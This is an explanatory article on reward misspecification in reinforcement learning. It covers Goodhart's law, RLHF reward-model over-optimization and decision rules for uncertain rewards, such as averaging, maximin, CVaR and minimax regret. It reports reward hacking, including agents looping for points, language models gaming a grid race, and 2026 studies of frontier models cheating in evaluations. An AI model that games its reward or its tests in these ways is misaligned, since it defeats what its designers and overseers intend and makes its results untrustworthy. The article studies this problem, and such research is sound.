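# Reward misspecification as a reason for cautious, worst-case-aware objectives in reinforcement learning

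## Imperfect rewards and the cautious alternatives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer chooses the rule that produces this number, and the rule seldom captures everything the designer wants. This mismatch is called reward misspecification. Some researchers try to improve the reward. Others accept that it will stay imperfect and change the agent's objective so that the agent pursues the reward more cautiously.

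At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy reward, which the agent actually receives. The true reward would score behaviour as the designer intends, but usually nobody has written it down. A difference between the two matters only if it can change which policy scores best, so doubling every reward, for example, has no effect.

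OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to raise it.

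The learning algorithm had worked properly, since circling was the better policy as measured by points. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. A boat that earned points for getting nearer to the finish, and lost as many for moving away, would gain nothing by circling.

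### Three kinds of error

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort mistakes in reward functions into three kinds, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants to shorten commutes and limit hard acceleration because hard acceleration adds to carbon emissions. A designer who includes both aims but gives acceleration too little weight makes a misweighting error. An ontological error replaces one concept with a similar one, such as using average speed instead of average commuting time. A scope error measures over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

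To see when such errors do harm, the researchers built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the agent's neural network, and scored the results by the true reward. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped car never arrived.

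The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some threshold size. By the paper's count, the harmful proxies included one of the four misweighted ones, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. Nine hand-built examples are too few to rank the kinds of error by danger, and some of the judgments of harm depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, while the proxy was medical risk. The larger networks lowered the risk by using more insulin, which many people would call a success.

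A designer who tested these proxies beforehand would have found most of them good. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a given agent and found it strongly positive in most cases, including some where training on the proxy then lowered the true reward.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, and their differences affect how much damage to expect.

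Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and cannot be avoided. Let the proxy M equal the true goal G plus independent random noise, with both G and the noise normally distributed around zero. Then an option with proxy score m has an expected true value of

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 10 is worth only 5 on average. But expected true value still rises with the proxy score, so optimizing harder never hurts.

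In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into unusual states where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Points go with progress when boats race, but not when a boat circles in a lagoon. Similarly, speed goes with short commutes when cars merge, but not when a car parks on the ramp. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher alters grades without students learning any more. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The usual example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

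Extremal Goodhart explains why a stronger optimizer can do worse. Unusual states with high proxy scores are often hard to find or reach, so a weak agent usually stays in the ordinary states where the designer checked the proxy. An agent with more network capacity, longer training or finer control is more likely to reach the unusual states, where the proxy may no longer match the designer's goal.

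### Rewards learned from people

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the reward model's score. A one-point lead then means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning next adjusts the language model to score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as

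maximize: expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, π the policy in training and π₀ a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The deduction is therefore a divergence penalty, and β sets its strength.

The reward model is a proxy, like the boat's score. Developers also use AI judges in place of human ones, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code. Wang and colleagues argue that these are proxies too, because the trained model inherits an AI judge's blind spots, and a checker that tests only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

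In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the result gets worse. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

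As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then declined. Training past that peak is over-optimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d × (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α reflects the early benefit and β (a different quantity from the penalty strength above) the rate at which the proxy's errors eat it up. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score that optimization could reach. The researchers also point out that well-behaved random noise in the proxy would have slowed the rise without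 ever reversing it, so something worse than regressional Goodhart must be at work. One limit of the experiment is that the gold standard was itself a network. The curve shows how a student model parts company with its teacher, and human judgement could diverge from a reward model sooner or later than that.

More comparison data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain were proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence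 for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

### The problem in 2026

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) recreates the boat race as a small text grid that a language model navigates by choosing moves. The model earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score tracks real progress around the course. After reinforcement learning on the observed reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward settled at about 22 and their hidden score near 0, compared with a hidden score of about 50 for completing laps. The same models had shown no such gap before training. A much larger model that drove proper laps without this training collected an observed reward of only 24, so switching from the loop to laps would have raised the smaller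 models' observed reward very little.

In one commercial case, a learned reward went wrong unnoticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI had trained the models with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. An audit comparing answers to the same problems found that this reward favoured those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Such mentions also increased, at nearly the same relative rate, in samples where nobody had asked for that personality. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI took months to find the cause.

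Frontier models now differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tested models in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and double figures for several competitors. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds mixed results across other benchmarks on whether more capable models hack more often, though he sees the hacks growing more sophisticated. The pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulations, where bigger networks did worse, therefore does not hold generally for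 language models. Training methods differ between developers and appear to matter a good deal.

### Four ways to decide under doubt

An agent can be cautious about its reward only if it represents how that reward might be wrong. One common representation is a set of candidate rewards, each of which might be the true one. The set can come from inferring what the designer meant, as in inverse reward design, or from an ensemble of separate reward models that disagree. The agent then needs a rule for choosing a policy when the candidates rank the policies differently.

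For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a garden. It can cut through a bed of plants, follow a path that brushes the edge of the bed, or stay where it is. The plants are weeds under reward A, which has probability 0.9, and the owner's prize flowers under reward B, which has probability 0.1.

| Option | Reward A (0.9) | Reward B (0.1) | Average | Worst case | CVaR, worst 20% | Largest regret |
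|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | −5 | 20 |
| Path | +6 | −1 | 5.3 | −1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Choice under the rule | | | Shortcut | Staying put | Path | Path |

Averaging weights each candidate reward by its probability. The shortcut scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and the path scores 5.3, so the robot drives through the flower bed. The flowers still count in the average, and the robot would switch to the path if the probability of reward B rose above about 17 percent.

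The worst-case, or maximin, objective selects the option whose lowest value across the candidate rewards is highest. Staying put never scores below zero, so the robot stays put and delivers nothing. The probabilities don't affect this choice, so the robot would stay put even if reward B had a one-in-a-million chance, provided that B remained in the set.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between averaging and maximin. It averages over a chosen worst fraction of cases, so at 100 percent it equals the ordinary average. This example uses the worst 20 percent. For the shortcut, half of that fraction is the 10 percent chance of −20 and the other half comes from the +10 cases, which gives −5. For the path, the same calculation averages −1 and +6 to give 2.5, so the robot follows the path. With other fractions, the robot stays put below about 12 percent, takes the path up to about 57 percent,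 and takes the shortcut above that.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same candidate. If A is true, the shortcut is best, and the path falls short of it by 4 and staying put by 10. If B is true, staying put is best, and the shortcut falls short by 20 and the path by 1. The robot takes the path because its largest shortfall is 4, compared with 10 for staying put and 20 for the shortcut. Like maximin, this rule ignores the probabilities, but it counts a missed delivery as a loss, so the robot does not stay put.

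Two other responses don't rely on the table. A designer who knows that the path has caused no complaints so far can make following it the reference policy and penalize departures from it, much as the KL term does in RLHF. Someone can also ask the owner about the plants, which removes one of the table's two columns.

### Risky outcomes and doubtful rewards

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is an older field that uses some of the same formulas, including CVaR, to address a different problem. It assumes that the reward function is correct and that the risk comes from the environment. For example, a robot walking beside a drop may slip, so the same policy produces a good return on most runs and a terrible one on a few. A risk-averse agent keeps its distance from the edge, accepting a slightly lower average return to make the terrible runs rarer.

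Aversion to risky outcomes does not correct a mistake in the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target quickly, expecting it to meet only grass and dirt paths. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the proxy reward and each step subtracts 1. The straight line through the lava takes 5 steps and the detour takes 9, so their proxy returns are 15 and 11. If the robot's moves always succeed, each route has only one possible return, so its variance is zero, and its worst case and CVaR both equal its average. Even a robot with the strongest possible aversion to risky outcomes therefore drives into the lava, as a robot with no such aversion would.

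More practice in a simulator would not help either. Although an agent can learn how often it slips by observing its slips, it cannot learn that lava is bad while the simulator gives a reward of 15 for every crossing.

The choice changes when the uncertainty is about the reward. The robot now has two candidate rewards, one with no penalty for crossing lava (probability 0.9) and one with a penalty of 100 (probability 0.1). The straight line is worth 15 under the first and −85 under the second, while the detour is worth 11 under both. Maximin, CVaR over the worst 20 percent and minimax regret all choose the detour. Plain averaging does too, because the detour averages 11 and the straight line 5. The attitude to risk therefore makes no difference in this example, and the robot avoids the lava because a person or a method included a reward that penalizes lava among the candidates.

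## The view that averaging over possible rewards is enough

The delivery robot drove through the flower bed when it averaged over its two candidate rewards. But Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has defended averaging in a series of online essays. He holds that an agent should maximize the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards. In his view, if this leads to bad behaviour, the designer has usually left some knowledge out of the average and should add it.

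### Averaging as a single reward

One property of averaging seems at first to count against him. An agent that averages over candidate rewards behaves exactly like an agent that has one reward and no doubts about it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a proof, adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. A policy's expected return adds up, over all states, the expected number of visits to each state times the reward there. The number of visits depends on the policy and the environment, but not on which reward is the true one. So for two candidates with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

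p₁ × (return under R₁) + p₂ × (return under R₂) = return under (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂),

and the same holds for any number of candidates. An engineer could give the delivery robot a single reward of 7 for the shortcut, 5.3 for the path and 0 for staying put, and it would behave no differently.

Uncertainty about the reward therefore does not by itself make an averaging agent cautious. The averaging robot near the lava took the detour only because averaging treats a small chance of a large penalty the same as a smaller, certain one. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows that averaging regret instead of reward makes no difference. Regret is measured from the best attainable return, which the agent's choices don't change.

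Armstrong describes the worst case for his own view in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Suppose the true reward U equals the proxy V plus an unknown error W. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the average reward is V. An agent that maximizes this average therefore maximizes the proxy, even though it accounts for the possibility that the proxy is wrong.

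But a designer rarely believes that opposite errors are equally likely. Armstrong imagines a nail factory whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal, while the true goal is nails. The error W is then nails minus pieces of metal. The opposite error would make the true goal twice the pieces of metal minus the nails, which nobody wants. A designer who fears over-optimization believes that the policy π\* that maximizes V would leave her worse off than some default policy π₀. In symbols, U(π₀) > U(π\*), which rearranges to

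W(π₀) − W(π\*) > V(π\*) − V(π₀).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because π\* is the best policy for V. The condition rules out more errors on one side than on the other, so the average error is no longer zero and the agent stops maximizing V alone. The condition also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can achieve a higher V(π\*). Armstrong accepts that this fact alone does not produce a good objective. A reader pointed out that the agent may find another policy with a very high V that the condition barely affects.

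### Knowledge missing from the average

*When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) starts with a robot on a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns the left-hand reward a probability of 50.1 percent, so it goes left and stays there forever.

Armstrong argues that this is the correct policy, even though it looks like over-optimization. Someone who cares only about the right square, but doesn't yet know which reward the robot will find more likely, should prefer a robot that commits to one square over one that goes back and forth. Going back and forth wastes turns on the middle square. She has reason to complain only after she learns that the robot found the other reward more likely.

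Armstrong says real cases seem more worrying than this example because designers know things about their goals that the example leaves out. The true reward is probably complicated, so a learning method that favours simple explanations will give it a low probability or leave it out altogether. The true reward may also be hard to optimize. If an hour's work gains 100 points under a crude candidate and 1 point under the true reward, an agent maximizing the average will put its work towards the crude one. Rescaling all the candidates to a common range removes this bias, although Armstrong notes that every standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

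Diminishing returns also change the robot's behavior. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1 / (1 + log n), so that after 100 turns it is worth about 0.18. The robot then keeps returning to both squares, however unequal its probabilities, as long as neither is zero. Armstrong thinks that much of the fear of over-optimization comes from overlooking diminishing returns. People know that twice as much friendship doesn't make up for having no fun, but they test their intuitions on rewards that simply add up.

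How far the robot satisfies an unlikely candidate reward also depends on the compromises available. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 points per turn under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its average is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses it. If the new square is instead worth 1.5 and −0.1, its average is 0.70, and the robot goes there at the expense of the right-hand reward, because averaging does not account for fairness between the candidates.

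Armstrong concludes that a designer need not worry too much about over-optimization if the candidates include the true reward with a fair probability, share a common scale and reflect any diminishing returns. He thinks the fair probability is the hardest condition to ensure. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that averaging can fully solve the problem, because the average is another imperfect proxy.

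### The example of 1000+5 variables

Armstrong's most detailed example comes from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables that people might care about. Spending x on a variable raises it from zero to √x. People certainly care about five of the variables and also about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

If the designer's reward is the average of the five known variables, the agent spends 200 on each, raising them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. If the reward is instead the average of all 105 variables that people care about, each unknown variable gets a tenth of the weight of a known one, because it has a 1 in 10 chance of being among the 105. The best plan then raises the known variables to about 8.2 and the unknown ones to about 0.8. It spends two thirds of the budget on variables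 that the first agent ignored, and raises the expected average over the 105 from 0.67 to 1.17.

Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the thousand variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. The agent leaves these barely above zero, which is a poor result if human values are fragile, so that losing one ingredient ruins the whole. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is about 99 percent.

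He therefore changes the agent's beliefs about value so that a world is only as good as the lowest of the 105 variables that people care about. The agent still averages over the possible sets of 105 but behaves much more cautiously. Since at most 99 variables are stiff, at least one of the hundred unknown variables that matter must be ordinary, so the agent raises all the ordinary variables to the same level as the known five. When there are few stiff variables, it mostly neglects them and gambles that none counts. Once there are about 40, that gamble is hopeless, and the agent treats all 1,005 variables as essential.

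This minimum is taken over the ingredients of a good outcome within each candidate reward, whereas maximin takes the minimum across the candidates. Armstrong's agent is cautious because it believes that value is fragile, and it would take more risks if it believed otherwise. However, the example gives the agent a complete list of the variables that might matter, which Armstrong acknowledges a real designer may not have.

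### The argument against taking a minimum

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers a minimum must have a reason to expect it to work better, and that the same reason can improve the average. Suppose someone objects to the robot's route through the flower bed. If she thinks the plants are more likely to be prize flowers than the robot assumes, she can raise that probability until the averaging robot takes the path. If she thinks crushing them is worse than −20, she can lower that value, and at anything below −37 the robot takes the path even with the original probabilities. In both cases the robot still weighs the flowers against the delivery, which a minimum cannot do.

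To show the drawback of taking a minimum, Armstrong sorts the things that might matter into ordinary goods, necessities and possible disasters. The ordinary goods add up, but they have no value if a necessity is missing. Suppose there are 10²⁴ possible necessities and the agent knows that only one is real. An agent that maximizes the minimum over these possibilities protects each one as if it were certain to be the real one.

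It can also lead the agent to give up unlimited value for almost nothing. Suppose there are 100 possible necessities, of which one is real, and one of the hundred has already failed. The world also contains 1,000 units of ordinary goods. Someone offers a plan that would destroy 999 of them for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the failed item.

| | Average over candidates | Lowest candidate |
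|---|---|---|
| Refuse the plan | 990 | 0 |
| Accept the plan | about 0.99 | 0.000001 |

A maximin agent accepts the plan because refusing scores zero under the candidate reward in which the failed item was the real necessity. It would also accept if the plan destroyed a billion units, as long as one was left. A minimax-regret agent would refuse, because accepting could fall 999 units short of the best choice, while refusing could fall short by only a millionth of a unit. The example therefore counts against maximin, but not against every rule that ignores probabilities.

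Armstrong calls his general claim, that a well-built average can always match or beat a minimum, "not fully proven". He also allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if designers tend to be too clever when they write down trade-offs. The argument is least convincing when the reason for caution is distrust of the probabilities. A designer who can't tell whether the chance of prize flowers is 1 percent or 30 percent can average those figures too, and get 15.5 percent. The robot then takes the shortcut because of a number she has little reason to believe.

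### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers three options that are all worth exactly zero, each estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from picking it is also 0.85. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper originally reported. A 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

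Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the option's value before anyone has measured it. With normal distributions centred on zero, this multiplies each estimate by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), the factor from regressional Goodhart. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same, but otherwise it can change. Suppose that true values have a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 10 with a noise variance of 3, and option B has an estimate of 6 with a noise variance of one third. Shrinkage reduces A's estimate to 2.5 and B's to 4.5, so the agent should choose B.

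This supports Armstrong, because an agent with accurate beliefs about its errors avoids suspiciously high scores without any worst-case rule. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through several such cases. In one, the size of the error varied at random from action to action, so a very high proxy score mostly reflected a large error, and the expected true value was highest at moderate scores.

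The correction is only as accurate as the prior. If the agent wrongly believes that option A's estimate is as precise as B's, it values A at 7.5, chooses it and gets 2.5 on average. The AI Safety Camp team observes that an agent with estimated beliefs is still maximizing a proxy, and that adding beliefs about those beliefs would only repeat the problem at another level.

Companies that run online experiments face the same difficulty when they use one set of results both to choose the best version of a product and to measure how good it is. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after such selection. Their method, developed at Meta, adjusts the shrinkage separately for each experiment. In a fuller version, Mudd and five co-authors (2026) report that it reduced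 bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A wrong prior therefore does not always ruin an estimate, but these researchers were correcting estimates from real experiments, and no experiment can measure the true reward directly.

### Landmines and optimizers

A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* replied with a case that seems to call for a minimum. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines. The driver can't predict where they are, but knows that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit one. Suppose there are two equally good roads and one mine. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road has no reason to prefer one, and may always take the same road. An opponent who knows this habit will mine that road. If the driver tosses a coin instead, the chance of hitting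 the mine is one half wherever it is. To find this strategy, the driver has to plan for the worst distribution of mines, which the reader thought looked a lot like taking a minimum.

Armstrong had already conceded something similar when a reader asked how the 2018 essay's model handled adversarial agents, replying, "It doesn't, not really." *Knightian uncertainty*, which rejects maximin, also connects the rule with adversaries. It associates maximin with "Paranoid Perry", an imaginary agent who assumes that everything unknown will turn out in the most hostile way.

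A search for high scores can exploit flaws in a reward function much as an adversary would, even though nobody put them there on purpose. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue about computer security from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one character argues that the danger comes less from the adversary than from the optimization. A process that selects for a flaw's effects will find the flaw, even if random inputs would almost never reveal it.

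The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example of optimization that does serious harm without any hostile intent. A world contains amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, neither below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The world's true value is x + y. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness brings the world to about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth draws on a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that under fairly general conditions, maximizing a proxy reduces everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level.

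The optimizer removes beauty only because beauty uses up resources, although an opponent who hated beauty would have chosen the same y. The true reward does not change in response to the agent's plans, whereas the position of a mine can. Maximizing the minimum over candidate rewards does not necessarily help either. If the candidates are "happiness" and "happiness plus beauty", happiness alone is never the larger, so a maximin agent maximizes only happiness and ends at 4.25. An averaging agent reaches 5.05 if it gives beauty a 10 percent chance of counting, and 6.47 at 50 percent, close to the maximum of 6.64. If the candidates are instead "happiness" and "beauty", both maximin and averaging with equal probabilities reach the maximum.

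## The view that an agent should plan for the worst plausible reward

Averaging over possible rewards requires probabilities, and a designer may have none that she trusts. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to choose without reliable probabilities. Some judge each option by its worst case, and reinforcement-learning researchers have built agents that do the same when the reward is uncertain.

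### Choosing without a probability

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls, each black or red. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, but the mix in urn B is unknown. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People typically have no preference between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this pattern. Someone who prefers urn A whichever colour they bet on acts as if black and red each had less than a 50 percent chance in urn B, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

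Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that such a person considers a range of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected winnings within that range. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, the person values a bet on either colour from that urn at $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences lead to this rule. Most of their axioms are standard in expected-utility theory, such as the axiom that preferences are transitive. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who likes two options equally likes a random mixture of them at least as much. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever urn B contains, so the mixture is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $40. Expected-utility theory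 rules out such a gain from hedging because its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state of the world. A person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

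In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended minimax solutions for problems in which a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their axioms imply Wald's criterion. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys later models for beliefs that no single prior can express.

The rule is less cautious than maximin, which kept the robot in the house. If the designer knows only that the chance of prize flowers is between 1 and 30 percent, the lowest expected value of the shortcut is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The path's lowest expected value is 3.9 and staying put scores 0, so the robot takes the path. It would stay put only if the range extended above about 86 percent. Maximin over the candidate rewards is the extreme case in which the range runs from 0 to 100 percent.

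The theorem shows that the rule is coherent for someone who values hedging. A defender of averaging can reply that the full independence axiom is correct and that this kind of hedging has no value. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that using the minimum will lead to better results, which is what Armstrong asked of the rule's defenders. Because it derives the range from a person's choices, it doesn't help a designer decide how wide to make the range.

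### A game against an adversary who picks the reward

In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert at work and tries to do at least as well without knowing the reward. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The designer therefore has to know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. The apprentice looks for the policy π that solves

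maximize over π: the minimum over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E),

where w is the list of weights, μ(π) holds the expected total of each feature under the apprentice's policy, and μ_E holds the expert's totals. Since the adversary can put all the weight on one feature, the apprentice is maximizing its smallest lead over the expert on any single feature.

The adversary can never force this lead below zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever side moves first, provided the apprentice may choose among policies at random. If the adversary moved first, the apprentice would know the reward and could use the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's. So some random mixture of policies does at least as well as the expert under every allowed set of weights.

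To find that mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then reduces the weights of the features on which this policy did well, so that the next policy concentrates on the neglected ones. After many rounds, the apprentice picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

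Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulation of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. They compared it with an earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that reproduces the expert's feature totals. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also averaged 1.1, while the worst-case apprentice drove just as fast but averaged 0.5. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied all of this, while the worst-case apprentice drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. The apprentice drove the same way when it had no expert to watch.

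The apprentice improved on the bad expert because the features already encoded that collisions are bad. With the fast expert, it still crashed once every two seconds because the guarantee also covers a reward that counts only speed, and under that reward slowing down at all would leave the apprentice behind the expert.

A designer who isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Any change from the expert's total for that feature then counts as a loss under one of the two. Syed and Schapire point out that if she does this for every feature, the apprentice's guaranteed lead over the expert falls to zero and it copies the expert. A worst-case agent that knows nothing about which features are good or bad therefore imitates behaviour it has seen.

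### The written reward as evidence

The adversary in this game may choose any weights, however implausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues narrow the choice by treating the designer's written reward as evidence of what she wanted. Because she wrote it with particular environments in mind, it is good evidence only of what she wanted in those. They compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would probably have said so.

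The method, inverse reward design, begins with a model of the designer. She is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true standard. Let w be a candidate for the true weights and w̃ the weights she wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that the robot would produce on the training map if it followed w̃. Her probability of writing w̃ is then proportional to

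exp(β × w · φ̃),

where w · φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. A high β describes a designer who rarely writes a bad reward, and β = 0 describes one who writes rewards at random.

Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which keeps the robot from favouring a candidate just because it scores all behaviour highly.

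For example, suppose the training map has a 6-step dirt path and a 4-step route across grass, and each step lowers the reward by 1. The reward the designer wrote sends the robot along the dirt path. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt path is worth 2 less to her than the grass route. If each step on grass is worth 1 less to her than a step on dirt, the dirt path is worth 2 more. Suppose also that β = 1 and that half of the rewards she could have written lead to each route. She would then choose a reward that leads to the dirt path with probability 12 percent if she doesn't mind grass and 88 percent if she dislikes it. A robot that initially gives these two possibilities equal probability therefore ends up assigning an 88 percent probability to her disliking grass.

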